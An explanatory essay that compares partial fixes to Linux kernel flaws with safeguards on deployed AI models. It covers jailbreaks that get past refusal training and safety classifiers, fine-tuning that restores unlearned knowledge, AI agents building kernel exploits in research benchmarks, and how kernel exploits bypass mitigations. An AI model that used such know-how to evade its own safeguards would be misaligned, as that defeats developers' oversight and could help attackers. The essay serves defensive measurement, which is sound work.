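# Measuring what remains exploitable in a deployed AI model after a partial safety fix: lessons from operating-system kernel mitigations

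## Partial fixes in kernels and in deployed AI models

A partial fix is a change to a deployed system that blocks some known attacks but has not been shown to block the rest. Operating-system developers have shipped such changes for about two decades, mostly to make programming errors harder to exploit. Companies that run large AI models now ship them too, typically after someone reports a way to get a model to give help it should refuse. The system's residual exploitability, meaning what an attacker can still achieve after the fix and how much effort that takes, is much harder to measure than the fix itself.

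### How a kernel flaw becomes an exploit

A kernel is the core program of an operating system. It allocates memory and processor time and keeps programs and users separate. Ordinary programs run with limited rights and must go through the kernel for anything beyond them, while the kernel's code runs without those limits.

Most of the Linux kernel is written in C, a language that doesn't check whether a write to memory lands where it should. A misplaced write in a word processor crashes the program or, at worst, exposes one user's files, but in the kernel it can give an attacker control of the whole machine, because kernel memory holds the records of who may do what. A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone make a system do what its owner forbids, and an exploit is a worked-out attack that uses a vulnerability to get a result the attacker wants. *SoK*, a 2026 survey by Hu, Ding and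 colleagues of attacks on Linux and defences against them, reports that memory errors account for about 70% of the catalogued vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel.

Hu and colleagues analyzed 121 public exploits, covering 102 vulnerabilities, and found that most go through the same stages, starting with an internal error in the kernel. For instance, the kernel counts how many of its parts are using an object in memory so that it can reclaim the space when the count reaches zero. If a programmer forgot to raise the count somewhere, the kernel reclaims the space too early. Triggering that error corrupts memory because two parts of the kernel then use the same bytes for different things.

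Memory corruption alone often causes only a crash. The attacker still has to turn it into control, which means either a reliable way to read or write kernel memory or the ability to choose which instruction the processor runs next. The attacker then uses that control to gain administrator rights, usually, or sometimes to get secret data. A few logic errors give control directly, without corrupting memory.

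A defender can break this chain at any stage, but an attacker often has several ways through each one. Hu and colleagues catalogued 64 such steps and 51 defences against them.

### Patches and mitigations

Suppose a kernel function copies a user's input into a fixed-size slot without checking the input's length. The slot sits on the stack, a region of scratch memory that also stores the address the function will return to. An input that is too long runs past the end of the slot and can overwrite that address.

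A patch removes one particular flaw. Here it adds the missing length check, so even a highly skilled attacker cannot exploit this flaw on a machine that has installed the patch.

A mitigation is a defence that leaves flaws in place but makes them harder or impossible to exploit in certain ways. A common example is the stack canary, a secret value placed between a buffer on the stack and the function's return address. The kernel checks the value just before the function returns, so it can detect an input that has overwritten the canary on its way to the address. Unlike a patch, the canary also works against overflows that nobody has discovered yet. It has no effect on errors that corrupt other parts of memory, and it depends on a secret that a second flaw may expose. For this reason, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* lists canaries among "probabilistic defenses".

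Kernel developers also reduce the attack surface, the points and channels through which an attacker can act on a system. For example, they can limit which kernel functions an ordinary program may call.

The history of the Linux function set_fs shows how removing a risky feature can make a mitigation unnecessary. The function let kernel code temporarily lift the boundary between user memory and kernel memory. Code that failed to restore the boundary left kernel memory open to ordinary programs. Developers first added a check that ran on the way back to the user's program, but this left a short gap before the check took effect. They removed set_fs in version 5.10, and Hu and colleagues now class the check as obsolete. Most mitigations never become obsolete in this way. Developers keep them, even though public exploits get past 31 of the 51 defences in the survey, because there are always more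 undiscovered bugs.

### How developers guard a deployed model

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text and acquires abilities that nobody chose individually. The developer then adds safeguards in layers.

The innermost layer is safety training, in which the model learns to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse or block. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests, though each study sets its own threshold for "wide". Safety training has improved, but some jailbreaks still work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers usually express such results as an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided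 by the number of attempts, with a stated rule for what counts as an attempt and as a success. If every non-refusal counts as a success, Astra's rate is 8.5%. A stricter rule that counts only answers that would help an attacker could give a lower figure from the same test.

Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check a model's requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier fires, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to catch some harmless requests as well, and at launch they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions.

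Access controls determine who can use which version. Anthropic offers *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its most capable model for cybersecurity and life-sciences research, only to organisations it has vetted. Account monitoring addresses misuse that gets past the checks on individual requests. Anthropic retains all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company flags as potentially high risk (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

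Developers stack these layers because each one fails some of the time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make the remaining ones require so much time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

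A company that hosts its own model can change most of this after release without modifying the model. It can also close accounts, narrow access or, more slowly, train and release a new version of the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier in August 2026, built new training data from them and retrained it. This loosened the safeguard, and biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Because updates after release can loosen safeguards as well as tighten them, a measurement of what remains exploitable holds only for the configuration tested.

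Developers of open-weight models give up nearly all of these options. Anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model, run the model without any classifier, and train it to stop refusing.

### Why a model fix usually resembles a mitigation

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn about a jailbreak. Companies tend to put the fix in a classifier or in further refusal training. Either change blocks routes to the capability the jailbreak exposed but leaves that capability in the model.

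Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 therefore has all of Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities, behind the classifiers. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue more generally, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, that safeguards developers add to a finished model do not remove the unwanted capability, so adversaries can still draw it out.

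Retraining a flawed classifier is in some ways like patching code, but the result is harder to verify. A programmer who adds a length check can read the code and confirm that no overlong input gets past. A classifier learns its boundary from examples, so its developers can only test inputs and count how many it blocks. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attribute the difficulty to the fact that machine-learning models are shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, which makes their vulnerabilities harder to identify precisely. Even the repair of a single reported technique is therefore measured as a rate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), for example, reports that a classifier blocks one such technique in over 99% of cases.

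The comparison with kernels is inexact in two ways. First, kernel developers patch the bugs they know about and rely on mitigations for the bugs that nobody has reported, whereas AI developers respond even to reported problems with something like a mitigation. Second, no kernel user has a legitimate need to overwrite kernel memory, but many of a model's users have a legitimate need for the capability that worries its developer. For example, the ability to find software flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers.

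Two British agencies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, have backed applying software vulnerability disclosure practices to AI safeguards. One question they left for further research is how developers should mitigate reported weaknesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

### Would removing the knowledge be a true patch?

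The strongest objection to this is that a developer could remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. No jailbreak can extract knowledge that the model doesn't contain, so removing it would be a complete patch.

Developers have tried this mainly through unlearning, which trains a finished model to suppress a body of knowledge, and data filtering, which removes the relevant text before training so that the model never learns it. Researchers test both by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further, on the missing subject to see how quickly the knowledge returns.

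Current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning, as Rathi and Radford note in reviewing earlier work. This suggests that the knowledge was still in the model and that unlearning had blocked access to it, as a kernel mitigation would.

Filtering the training data works much better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to tampering as models with the best safeguards added after training, and they withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning (a token is a word or part of one). Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and deleted individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they deleted whole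 documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further, again with medicine. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text and then, once every 50 training steps, trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the deleted documents. To test recovery, they counted how many tokens of medical articles each model had to be trained on before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. At about one billion parameters, recovery took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering followed by unlearning, and 2.09 million after their own method. The last figure is about twenty times the figure for filtering alone, and about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens used to train a model of that size originally. All three figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies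 used different models, subjects and tests of recovery, so no figure should be quoted alone.

The closest equivalent to a true patch may be a technique that confines the unwanted knowledge to a small subset of the model's parameters during training, so that the developer can delete them before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out the further advantage that this produces two models, one of which keeps the capability for trusted users.

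The objection is right in principle, but it applies best to decisions a developer makes before training. A company that receives a jailbreak report cannot refilter its data and retrain the model within a week. The fine-tuning results also concern attackers who have the weights. Filtering out knowledge is much closer to a patch against someone who can only send requests to a hosted model, although a model with web search can look up some of what the filter removed.

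### What the coverage figures measure

People often judge the strength of a partial fix by two percentages. Route coverage is the share of known attack methods that a defence addresses; Hu and colleagues use "defense coverage" in nearly the same sense. Deployment coverage is the share of running systems or access points where the defence is switched on. For Linux, deployment coverage depends on each distributor's default settings. For a hosted model, the access points include the company's own app, its API and the cloud services that resell the model.

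Residual exploitability is what an attacker can still achieve after a fix and how much effort it takes. Neither percentage measures the outcome or the effort.

Suppose a fix blocks 9 of 10 known routes and is switched on in 80 of 100 systems. Route coverage is 90% and deployment coverage is 80%. Multiplying them gives 72%, which means that 28% of the 1,000 pairings of a route with a system remain open. That share would equal an attacker's chance of success if the attacker picked one system and one route at random and every open route always worked, but not in general.

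Real attackers choose. Assume that the nine routes always work where the fix is absent, and let the attacker's knowledge and the reliability of the tenth route vary:

| Attacker | Systems that fall, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Knows one of the nine blocked routes and nothing else | 20 |
| Knows the tenth route, which always works | 100 |
| Knows all ten; the tenth works once in 100 tries, and each system locks the attacker out after three | about 22 |
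| The same attacker, with no limit on tries | 100, given time |

The third figure is the sum of the 20 unprotected systems and about 3% of the other 80. Neither coverage figure changes from row to row. An attacker who needs only one system and can tell which ones lack the fix succeeds in every row.

The percentages also give every route equal weight, although attackers use some more than others. Of the 64 steps that Hu and colleagues catalogued, 8 appear in 20 or more exploits each, so a defence could cover most of the list and still miss the steps attackers use most. Route coverage counts only known routes. If a fix blocks nine of ten known routes, a fixed test that replays the old attacks will show that nine fail. In an adaptive attack, the attacker responds to the defence by trying the tenth route or looking for a new one.

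For the third attacker in the table, a statement of residual exploitability would be roughly this: one known route remains on 80 systems, with about a 3% chance of success before lockout, and every attack that worked before the fix still works on the other 20.

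## What kernel mitigations stopped and what still got through

Most Linux mitigations keep the kernel away from memory that user programs control, hide where things are in memory, limit where the processor can jump, or check that important data is intact. Each of these four approaches depends on conditions that an attacker may be able to break.

Kernel developers also distinguish between probabilistic and deterministic defences, as Cook (2017) explains in *Linux Kernel Self-Protection*. A probabilistic defence works only while the attacker does not know some fact about the running machine, such as a memory address. A deterministic defence blocks attackers whatever they know, usually because the processor enforces it. Cook considers probabilistic defences weaker, since one leak can defeat them, but still worth having.

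### How the four families work

An attacker who can run an ordinary program can fill that program's memory with anything, including instructions and fake kernel records. If the kernel can use that memory freely, an attacker who has redirected the kernel only needs to point it there. Many processors can now block the kernel from executing code in user memory. They can also block it from reading or writing that memory, except when the kernel deliberately copies data to or from a program.

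This separation requires a processor with the feature, or software that emulates it. It also depends on the copying routines, because the kernel lifts the ban each time it copies, and an error there can expose or overwrite kernel memory. The separation covers only user memory. The Linux kernel documentation describes the effect as "forcing attacks to operate entirely in kernel memory", which makes them harder but still possible.

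Kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR) loads the kernel at a different place in memory each time the machine starts, so attackers who want to reuse a piece of kernel code or change a particular record must first find its address. A wrong guess can crash the machine, which may alert its owner. But the kernel's code moves as a single block, so one leaked address reveals the position of all of it.

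Randomisation also needs enough possible values. Linux can randomly shift its stack on every request from a program, but Hu and colleagues note that the shift has only five bits of randomness, or 32 values. If the machine keeps running after a wrong guess, the chance of at least one correct guess in n attempts is 1 − (31/32)^n, which is about 64% after 32 attempts and 96% after 100.

Other defences randomise or divide the heap, the memory that the kernel hands out on request. The kernel keeps heap memory in caches, which are pools of equal-sized slots. Attackers usually want a particular object to land next to the corrupted one, or in the slot it has just vacated. Three defences make this harder:

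- Freelist randomisation shuffles the order in which the kernel hands out the slots of a new cache.
- Randomised heap caches are several copies of each cache. The kernel assigns each place in its code that requests memory to one of the copies, and the assignment changes at every start.
- Dedicated caches hold sensitive objects apart from everything else.

Shuffling slots helps less if the attacker can allocate many objects, as Cook pointed out soon after Linux adopted it. Keeping objects in different caches works only while memory stays in its cache, but the kernel recycles empty pages from one cache to another. In *Kernel Security in the Wild*, Maar (2025) describes attacks that exploit this recycling as powerful but often unreliable, and failed attempts can crash the machine. Maar also shows that attackers can sometimes learn a secret address without a second flaw, because side channels,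 such as small differences in how long an operation takes, can reveal the exact location of objects on the heap.

The third family restricts jumps. The kernel stores many function pointers, which are addresses it will later jump to, and an attacker who overwrites one decides what the processor runs next. Control-flow integrity checks the destination before the jump. The Linux versions allow jumps only to the start of a function, and the version in the Android kernel also requires the function to have the type the caller expects. The check fails if the attacker can modify the kernel's code or if a permitted function is useful to them. It also doesn't cover eBPF programs, which are small programs that users can load into the kernel and that the kernel compiles at runtime.

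The fourth family is integrity checks. The kernel keeps many records in linked lists, where each entry points to its neighbours and they point back. Before removing an entry, the kernel can confirm that these pointers agree. An attacker can defeat such a check by forging data that passes it, or by using the corrupted data before the check runs. A check can also miss kinds of error that it doesn't recognise. For example, the kernel checks reference counts for impossible values, so it misses a count that reaches zero too early because a programmer forgot to raise it.

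### How Hu and colleagues decided that a defence had failed

Hu and colleagues gathered their 121 exploits, all published since 2015, from hacking contests such as Pwn2Own and Google's kernelCTF, academic and industry conferences, and security researchers' blogs. Some of the 102 vulnerabilities have more than one exploit. Hu and colleagues split each exploit into steps and grouped the recurring steps into 64 attack vectors.

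Hu and colleagues then matched each of the 51 defences to the vectors it is supposed to block. An exploit is applicable to a defence if it uses one of those vectors. For each defence and vector, they report how many applicable exploits can get past the defence, so "19 of 68" means that 68 exploits use the vector and 19 of them can still use it with the defence on. They call a defence effective if no collected exploit gets past it, moderate if some do, and unsafe if all do. By this rule, 20 defences are effective and 31 are moderate or unsafe.

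A single exploit can bypass several defences. In one exploit for a 2021 flaw, the attacker leaks heap addresses to get past the linked-list check, then leaks a code address to defeat KASLR.

These verdicts are expert judgements about exploits that other people wrote. Hu and colleagues published their step-by-step analysis of each exploit, but they do not describe running the exploits on kernels with and without a defence. Some exploits are also older than the defence they were judged against. The 68 judged against randomised heap caches include some from 2021 and 2022, and Linux gained that defence in 2023. In such cases the verdict covers only whether the exploit would have worked as written, not what its author would have done on meeting the defence.

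### How a defence can end one technique and leave the system exploitable

The table gives some of the counts from Hu and colleagues.

| Defence | Technique it is meant to stop | Exploits that get past |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on executing user memory | Running the attacker's code from user memory | 0 of 12 |
| Ban on reading user memory | Moving the kernel's stack to memory the attacker has filled | 31 of 39 |
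| KASLR | Reusing fragments of existing kernel code | 33 of 33 |
| Freelist randomisation | Arranging objects within a heap cache | 66 of 68 |
| Dedicated caches | Arranging objects within a heap cache | 53 of 68 |
| Randomised heap caches | Arranging objects within a heap cache | 19 of 68 |
| Control-flow integrity | Redirecting execution | 4 or 6 of 70 |
| Marker beside the user's credentials | Overwriting the credentials | 12 of 12 |

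The first row shows the clearest success. Twelve exploits place code in user memory and try to make the kernel run it, and none of them works on a machine with the ban. Judged only on blocking this technique, the defence would score 100%.

Attackers who control the kernel's next instruction can instead string together fragments of code already in kernel memory, which the ban allows. Thirty-three exploits do this. They need to know where the fragments are, and all 33 can get past KASLR. Another ten exploits use whole kernel functions, either to run a command for the attacker or to switch off the separation features. The count of 0 of 12 therefore covers only attackers who try what the ban forbids while it is in force, and leaves out those who avoid it or disable it first.

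One defence can also work very well against one technique and badly against another, which a single success rate would hide. The ban on reading and writing user memory stopped all 12 exploits that run code there and all four that place fake kernel objects there, but 31 of the 39 exploits that move the kernel's stack can get past it.

On the heap, freelist randomisation stops two of 68 exploits, while randomised heap caches stop 49 (72%), the best result of the five defences against these exploits. Hu and colleagues call randomised caches effective in their discussion, although the defence is only moderate on their own scale. The same collection contains 22 exploits that move memory between caches. The one defence that Hu and colleagues match to this technique shuffles the order of memory pages, and 19 of the 22 exploits can get past it.

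Control-flow integrity looks strong, but the exact number of exploits that get past it is uncertain. Hu and colleagues give 4 of 70 (about 6%) in their diagram of the attack stages and 6 of 70 (about 9%) in their detailed table. Either way, at least 64 of the 70 exploits fail as written. The paper has other mismatches like this. Its text mentions 39 exploits that arrange objects within a cache, while the table has 68. Hu and colleagues may have added exploits late and not updated every number, and anyone who needs the precise figure should recompute it from the published data.

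Control-flow integrity also does not stop attacks that change data without redirecting jumps. Twelve exploits gain administrator rights by overwriting the record of a user's credentials. Linux once placed a marker beside this record to detect overwriting, but the marker was the same on every machine, so an attacker could write it back. All 12 exploits can get past it, and developers removed it in version 6.7. Another 24 exploits change which program the kernel launches with administrator rights, and 15 of them can get past the defence against this.

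Hu and colleagues found no defence for 23 of the 64 vectors. Six of these corrupt memory, ten turn corruption into control, and seven use that control or leak data. Some are very common, such as overwriting a function pointer on the heap, which appears in 48 exploits, and reading sensitive data from the heap, which appears in 33.

This doesn't mean that 23 complete attacks still work, because an attacker who overwrites a function pointer still needs the kernel to jump through it, and control-flow integrity may catch the jump.

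An exploit has to get through every stage, so the counts for individual defences don't determine how many exploits would work on a well-defended machine. Suppose ten exploits meet two defences, and each defence lets five through. If both let through the same five, half of the exploits still work. If one lets through the first five and the other the last five, none works. Hu and colleagues do not report how many of the 121 exploits would get past all the defences together.

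*Defects-in-Depth* (Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues, 2024) examined 26 public exploits for the Android kernel, which is based on Linux, and assessed whether any of eight defences available in the main version of that kernel would break each one. In 22 of the 26 cases, or about 85%, at least one defence would break the exploit. Two of the remaining four exploits tamper with the tables that translate memory addresses, and one replaces the ordinary file the kernel is writing to with a privileged one. The last redirects execution to a function that control-flow integrity permits.

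Hu and colleagues list a known bypass for 31 of 51 defences, counting a defence as bypassed if one exploit gets past it. Maar and colleagues find that eight defences can stop 22 of 26 exploits, counting an exploit as stopped if one defence breaks it. The results differ partly because the studies use different exploits, and partly because of these counting rules. A set of defences can together stop most exploits even if each defence can be bypassed individually.

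The Android figure, 22 of 26, covers only exploits as originally written. Maar and colleagues reworked two of the techniques and got past the defences meant to stop them. They judged one new version about as difficult as the original, although the attacker had to trigger the flaw more times. An attacker who adapts may therefore do better than a defender would expect from replaying old attacks.

### Why the defences failed

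Hu and colleagues sort the bypasses into three causes. They assign some defences to more than one cause, and KASLR to all three.

In ten defences, the attacker broke an assumption the defence relies on. Control-flow integrity, for example, checks jumps but assumes that the kernel's code is unmodified. Attackers who alter the tables that translate memory addresses can make that code writable and change it. The check may still work as designed, but the code around it no longer does what its developers intended.

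For 20 defences, the attacker targeted the defence itself, either by switching it off or by changing something it uses. This is the largest group by a clear margin. Cook wrote in 2017 that an attacker would already need control of the system to disable a deterministic defence. That is broadly right, but partial control can be enough. Exploits gain control in stages, and an early stage can let the attacker disable a defence that would have blocked a later one.

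In five defences, the attacker learned or controlled the information that the defence uses to tell good data from bad. For instance, Linux scrambles the pointers that link free heap slots, using a secret value and the slot's address, so that an attacker can't easily forge one. An attacker who obtains both can forge a pointer that passes the check, no matter how carefully the developers wrote the defence.

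The kernel documentation recommends planning for an attacker who can already read and write any part of kernel memory. Such an attacker can read every secret in it and change most of the data the checks rely on. Few real bugs give that much access at once, but this worst case helps explain why Hu and colleagues advise developers to prefer isolation and permissions over randomisation. Most of the 20 defences with no recorded bypass use isolation or permissions.

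Hu and colleagues' list of causes doesn't fully match their counts. It includes the ban on executing user memory among the defences that an attacker can defeat with leaked or controlled information, although they count no exploit that bypassed the ban. At the least, the count of 0 of 12 shouldn't be taken as evidence that the ban has no bypass. The list also omits three defences for which their tables record a bypass.

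### What collections of public exploits leave out

Hu and colleagues had no access to exploits that governments and criminals keep secret. They argue that this does not affect their assessment, because security researchers have already revealed many of the methods those groups commonly use. This is plausible for common methods but less so for rare ones, which are presumably the most worth keeping secret. Hu and colleagues accept that unpublished exploits may exist and describe their result as a lower bound.

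This error can only make the count of bypassed defences too low, because a newly revealed exploit can move a defence from unbypassed to bypassed, but nothing can move it back. If the judgements are otherwise correct, at least 31 defences have been bypassed and at most 20 have never been bypassed.

A more serious problem is that the collection contains only successes, because an attacker stopped by a defence usually has nothing to publish. Suppose 1,000 attackers try to reuse kernel code, and KASLR stops 967 of them. If the other 33 publish their exploits, the record shows 33 of 33 getting past KASLR. The record would look the same if only 33 attackers had tried and all had succeeded. The count shows that KASLR can be beaten in many different exploits, but it can't be used to estimate how often attempts fail or how much work the defence adds.

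*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (October 2026) gives a rare account of an AI agent's failed attempts to exploit a flaw in a hardened Linux kernel. The agent tried to fill a freed slot with two well-known kinds of object, but both attempts failed because the kernel now allocates those objects from different caches. After the researchers explained the state of the heap and suggested another kind of object, the agent made progress, and together they completed an exploit that won a kernelCTF entry. In a collection like that of Hu and colleagues, this would be one more exploit that got past heap separation, even though the defence had blocked two approaches and made the agent depend on expert help.

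Hu and colleagues rate 20 defences as effective, but seven of these had no applicable exploit in the collection and another eight had only one. There is therefore very little evidence for 15 of the ratings. One of the seven is the now obsolete check on set_fs, which had a known gap that no collected exploit used.

A lack of applicable exploits can also be a sign that a defence works. For example, no exploit in the collection tries to run code placed on the kernel heap. Linux marks that memory as non-executable, and Cook describes such permissions as the most fundamental protection in the kernel. Attackers may have stopped trying because they know it would fail. But the count would also be zero if the technique had never interested anyone, so it isn't possible to tell from the count alone whether a defence is very successful or irrelevant.

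Even the total of 20 depends on whether one counts from the paper's diagram or its tables. Hu and colleagues' tables record one of three applicable exploits getting past a defence for compiled eBPF programs, but their diagram shows that step as fully blocked. The published total matches the diagram. A recount from the tables gives 19 defences with no recorded bypass and 32 with at least one.

The results also depend on which vulnerabilities each study included. Hu and colleagues left out attacks through hardware behaviour and the filesystem. Maar and colleagues left out logic errors and flaws in graphics drivers. They expect that including these would have shown Android devices to be more exposed, because the main Android kernel does not yet mitigate them effectively. Both studies therefore measure defences mainly against the kinds of flaw that the defences address. This is reasonable for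 comparing defences, but it overstates the share of an attacker's options that the defences cover.

Researchers can avoid part of the selection problem by fixing a set of tasks in advance and recording every result, including failures. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*. They gave AI agents 25 tasks based on real Linux vulnerabilities. Each task asked for one ingredient of an exploit, such as leaking the kernel's address or writing to a chosen object on the heap. A separate program checked whether the agent had produced that ingredient, and a crash did not count as success.

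The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Code running the older model Claude Opus 4.6, solved 14 of the 25 tasks when given only a description of the flaw and the patch, and 23 when also given a working example that triggered the flaw. Of the nine tasks that required leaking the kernel's address, which KASLR hides, it solved six without the example and eight with it. These are true success rates because the totals include the tasks it failed.

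These results still give little indication of how much any defence helps, because Jang and colleagues did not compare kernels with defences switched on and off. Every vulnerability in the set also came with a known way to trigger it, and several already had public exploits. The rate could be much lower for ordinary kernel bugs that nobody has yet tried to exploit.

*ExploitGym* (2026), another benchmark for AI agents, addresses both points. Its tasks can be run with KASLR on or off, and separately with or without a feature that gives ordinary users access to more kernel code. Some of its Linux tasks come from kernelCTF, where a working exploit already exists, but others come from syzbot, an automated system that reports kernel bugs whether or not anyone has exploited them. If the same agent attempts the same flaws with KASLR on and then off, with the same budget each time, the difference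 in its success rate estimates how much protection KASLR adds against that agent.

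## How attackers adapted and where deployment fell short

Since about 2011, attackers have usually responded to a new kernel defence by moving to a technique it doesn't cover, and developers have eventually blocked that technique too. Users benefit only if the companies that build their systems switch the new defences on, and many don't.

### The sequence since 2011

In 2011 Linux gained support for the processor feature that stops the kernel from executing code in user memory. In 2012 it also gained support for stopping the kernel from reading and writing user memory. In 2014 researchers got around both restrictions through the kernel's map of physical memory, which includes the pages that user programs have filled. The map was executable at the time, as Miller, Ghandat and colleagues recount in *System Register Hijacking* (2025). Developers have since made it non-executable, but attackers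 can still use it to put data where the kernel will read it.

Attackers who could no longer bring their own code reused code already in the kernel. Some used it to change the processor settings that enforce the bans. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, published an exploit of this kind in 2017, and Linux began locking those settings in 2019. In 2023 researchers described a way to keep the attacker's data on the kernel's own stack, where neither ban applies.

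Attackers also adapted on the heap. After developers separated objects into different caches, attackers began exploiting the way the kernel reuses memory between caches. These attacks often failed until Maar and others showed in 2024 that a timing side channel could make them much more reliable.

The most recent example concerns control-flow integrity. Miller and colleagues report that FineIBT, now the kernel's default version of this defence, blocks all previously known techniques for redirecting execution. They also present a new technique that bypasses it by tampering with registers that control the processor, and a fix that reduces performance by just under 1%. They treat KASLR and the ban on reading user memory as irrelevant against an attacker who can already run a program on the machine, because known methods defeat both.

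### Google's bounties as a measuring instrument

Google has paid for exploits to try to find out how much harder each defence made the attacker's job, which a chronology does not show. Since 2020 it has let researchers attack machines set up for the purpose, and those who break in through the kernel retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. The maximum reward rose from $50,000 in 2021 to about $133,000 in August 2022. Earlier in 2022, Google (2022) added a bonus for new techniques and raised some rewards for exploiting already public flaws from $31,337 to $71,337.

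In August 2022 the company added a test kernel with experimental mitigations against four categories of technique: writing past the end of a heap object, moving memory between caches, misusing objects of variable size, and corrupting the list of free heap slots. Vela (2022), in *Making Linux Kernel Exploit Cooking Harder*, forecast that the mitigations would make 9 of the 10 vulnerabilities received in the past year harder to exploit and 10 of the 13 exploits harder to carry out. The company offered an extra $21,000 for an exploit that clearly bypassed the new mitigations.

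Google reviewed the programme's 42 kernel exploit submissions in 2023. Some had bypassed the experimental mitigations, and all of these used a flaw in io_uring, a fairly new part of the kernel that speeds up input and output. Io_uring accounted for 60% of the past year's submissions and about $1 million of the $1.8 million paid since the programme began. Google restricted io_uring in its own products and renamed the programme kernelCTF.

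This outcome neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. Vela predicted that old exploits would become "more difficult", which could mean that an exploit took a week longer to write or that it stopped working altogether. The review doesn't include how many bypasses succeeded or how long they took. The review was still useful because it showed that all the bypasses came through one component, so Google could act against all of them by restricting that component.

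The next published figure is higher, at 44 unique successful exploits in about a year. Miller and colleagues report it for the hardened test kernel, which includes defences that ordinary Linux lacks or leaves off by default. Their abstract describes the same 44 as bounties for unique exploitation techniques, which is a stronger claim because two exploits can share a technique. On either description, if all 44 came from that kernel, researchers were getting past the experimental defences several times a month. Entries have continued since, including the one that researchers completed with an AI agent's help and described in October 2026.

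Nobody can read the strength of the defences directly from such a count, because it also depends on Google's rules:

- Google pays only for the first submission per flaw on each target, which holds the count down.
- On the hardened kernel, an exploit must work in at least 70% of runs. One that works a third of the time earns nothing, although it might satisfy a patient attacker.
- Google updates the hardened kernel far less often than its other targets, so researchers can use flaws that newer kernels have already fixed. This pushes the count up.
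- On the current long-term version of Linux, only the first submission per kernel version is eligible, and a new version arrives every two to four weeks. That allows roughly 13 to 26 standard payments a year, however weak the kernel is.

The count also omits researchers who tried and gave up, and the hours that successful ones spent. It also depends on the size of the rewards. SecurityWeek reported that in 2026 Google phased out some bonuses for exploits in its Chrome browser after a surge in AI-driven submissions, and that researchers noticed some Chrome rewards had fallen to a tenth of their old value. If kernel rewards fell similarly, submissions might drop without the kernel becoming any safer.

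### Defences that exist but are switched off

All the bounty results come from kernels that Google configured. To see what ordinary users get, Hu and colleagues installed the latest release of ten popular Linux distributions as of June 2023, 2024 and 2025, updated the kernel and recorded which hardening features were on. In 2025 the number ranged from 17 in MX Linux AHS, an edition for newer hardware, to 38 in Arch Hardened, which is built for security. Eight of the ten had more features on than in 2023, and the other two had the same number.

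Hu and colleagues conclude that distributions underuse four effective defences and that four of the ten have inappropriate settings. MX Linux AHS had KASLR off, although Linux enables it by default. openSUSE was the only distribution without a check on the amount of data the kernel copies to and from user programs. Neither project explained its choice to the researchers.

Randomised heap caches, the most successful defence against attackers arranging objects within a cache, were on by default in five of the ten distributions. Kernel age is probably part of the reason the other five didn't have them on. Debian 12, for example, uses a kernel series from December 2022, and Linux gained randomised caches in 2023. The survey gives every distribution equal weight and records only default settings, so it doesn't show what share of running machines have a defence. It does show that a user's protection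 depends heavily on which distribution they chose.

A defence can also be enabled but not cover the vulnerable code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another open-source operating system. The AI model Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote an exploit that gives full control of a server over the network. FreeBSD uses stack canaries, but it was compiled with an option that adds them only to functions containing character arrays. The buffer that overflowed held integers, so its function had no canary. Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged the flaw unexploitable from the source code, and learned that it was exploitable only because the model built the exploit.

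The gap is wider on Android, where phone makers adapt the main Android kernel for their own devices and decide which defences to include. Maar and colleagues had found that defences in the main kernel could stop 22 of 26 public exploits. They then examined 994 devices and found that the defences present would stop between 28.8% and 54.6% of the exploits' attack paths, depending on the maker, compared with 84.6% on the main kernel. This left between 45% and 71% of the paths open, about three to four and a half times the share on the main kernel.

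Phone makers are also slow to deliver patches. In one case that Maar describes, developers had known of a kernel flaw since 2017, but patches took almost two years to reach the affected devices, and attackers exploited the flaw. Maar's work on device drivers found that attackers can rely on publicly known flaws like this one and save themselves the effort of finding new ones.

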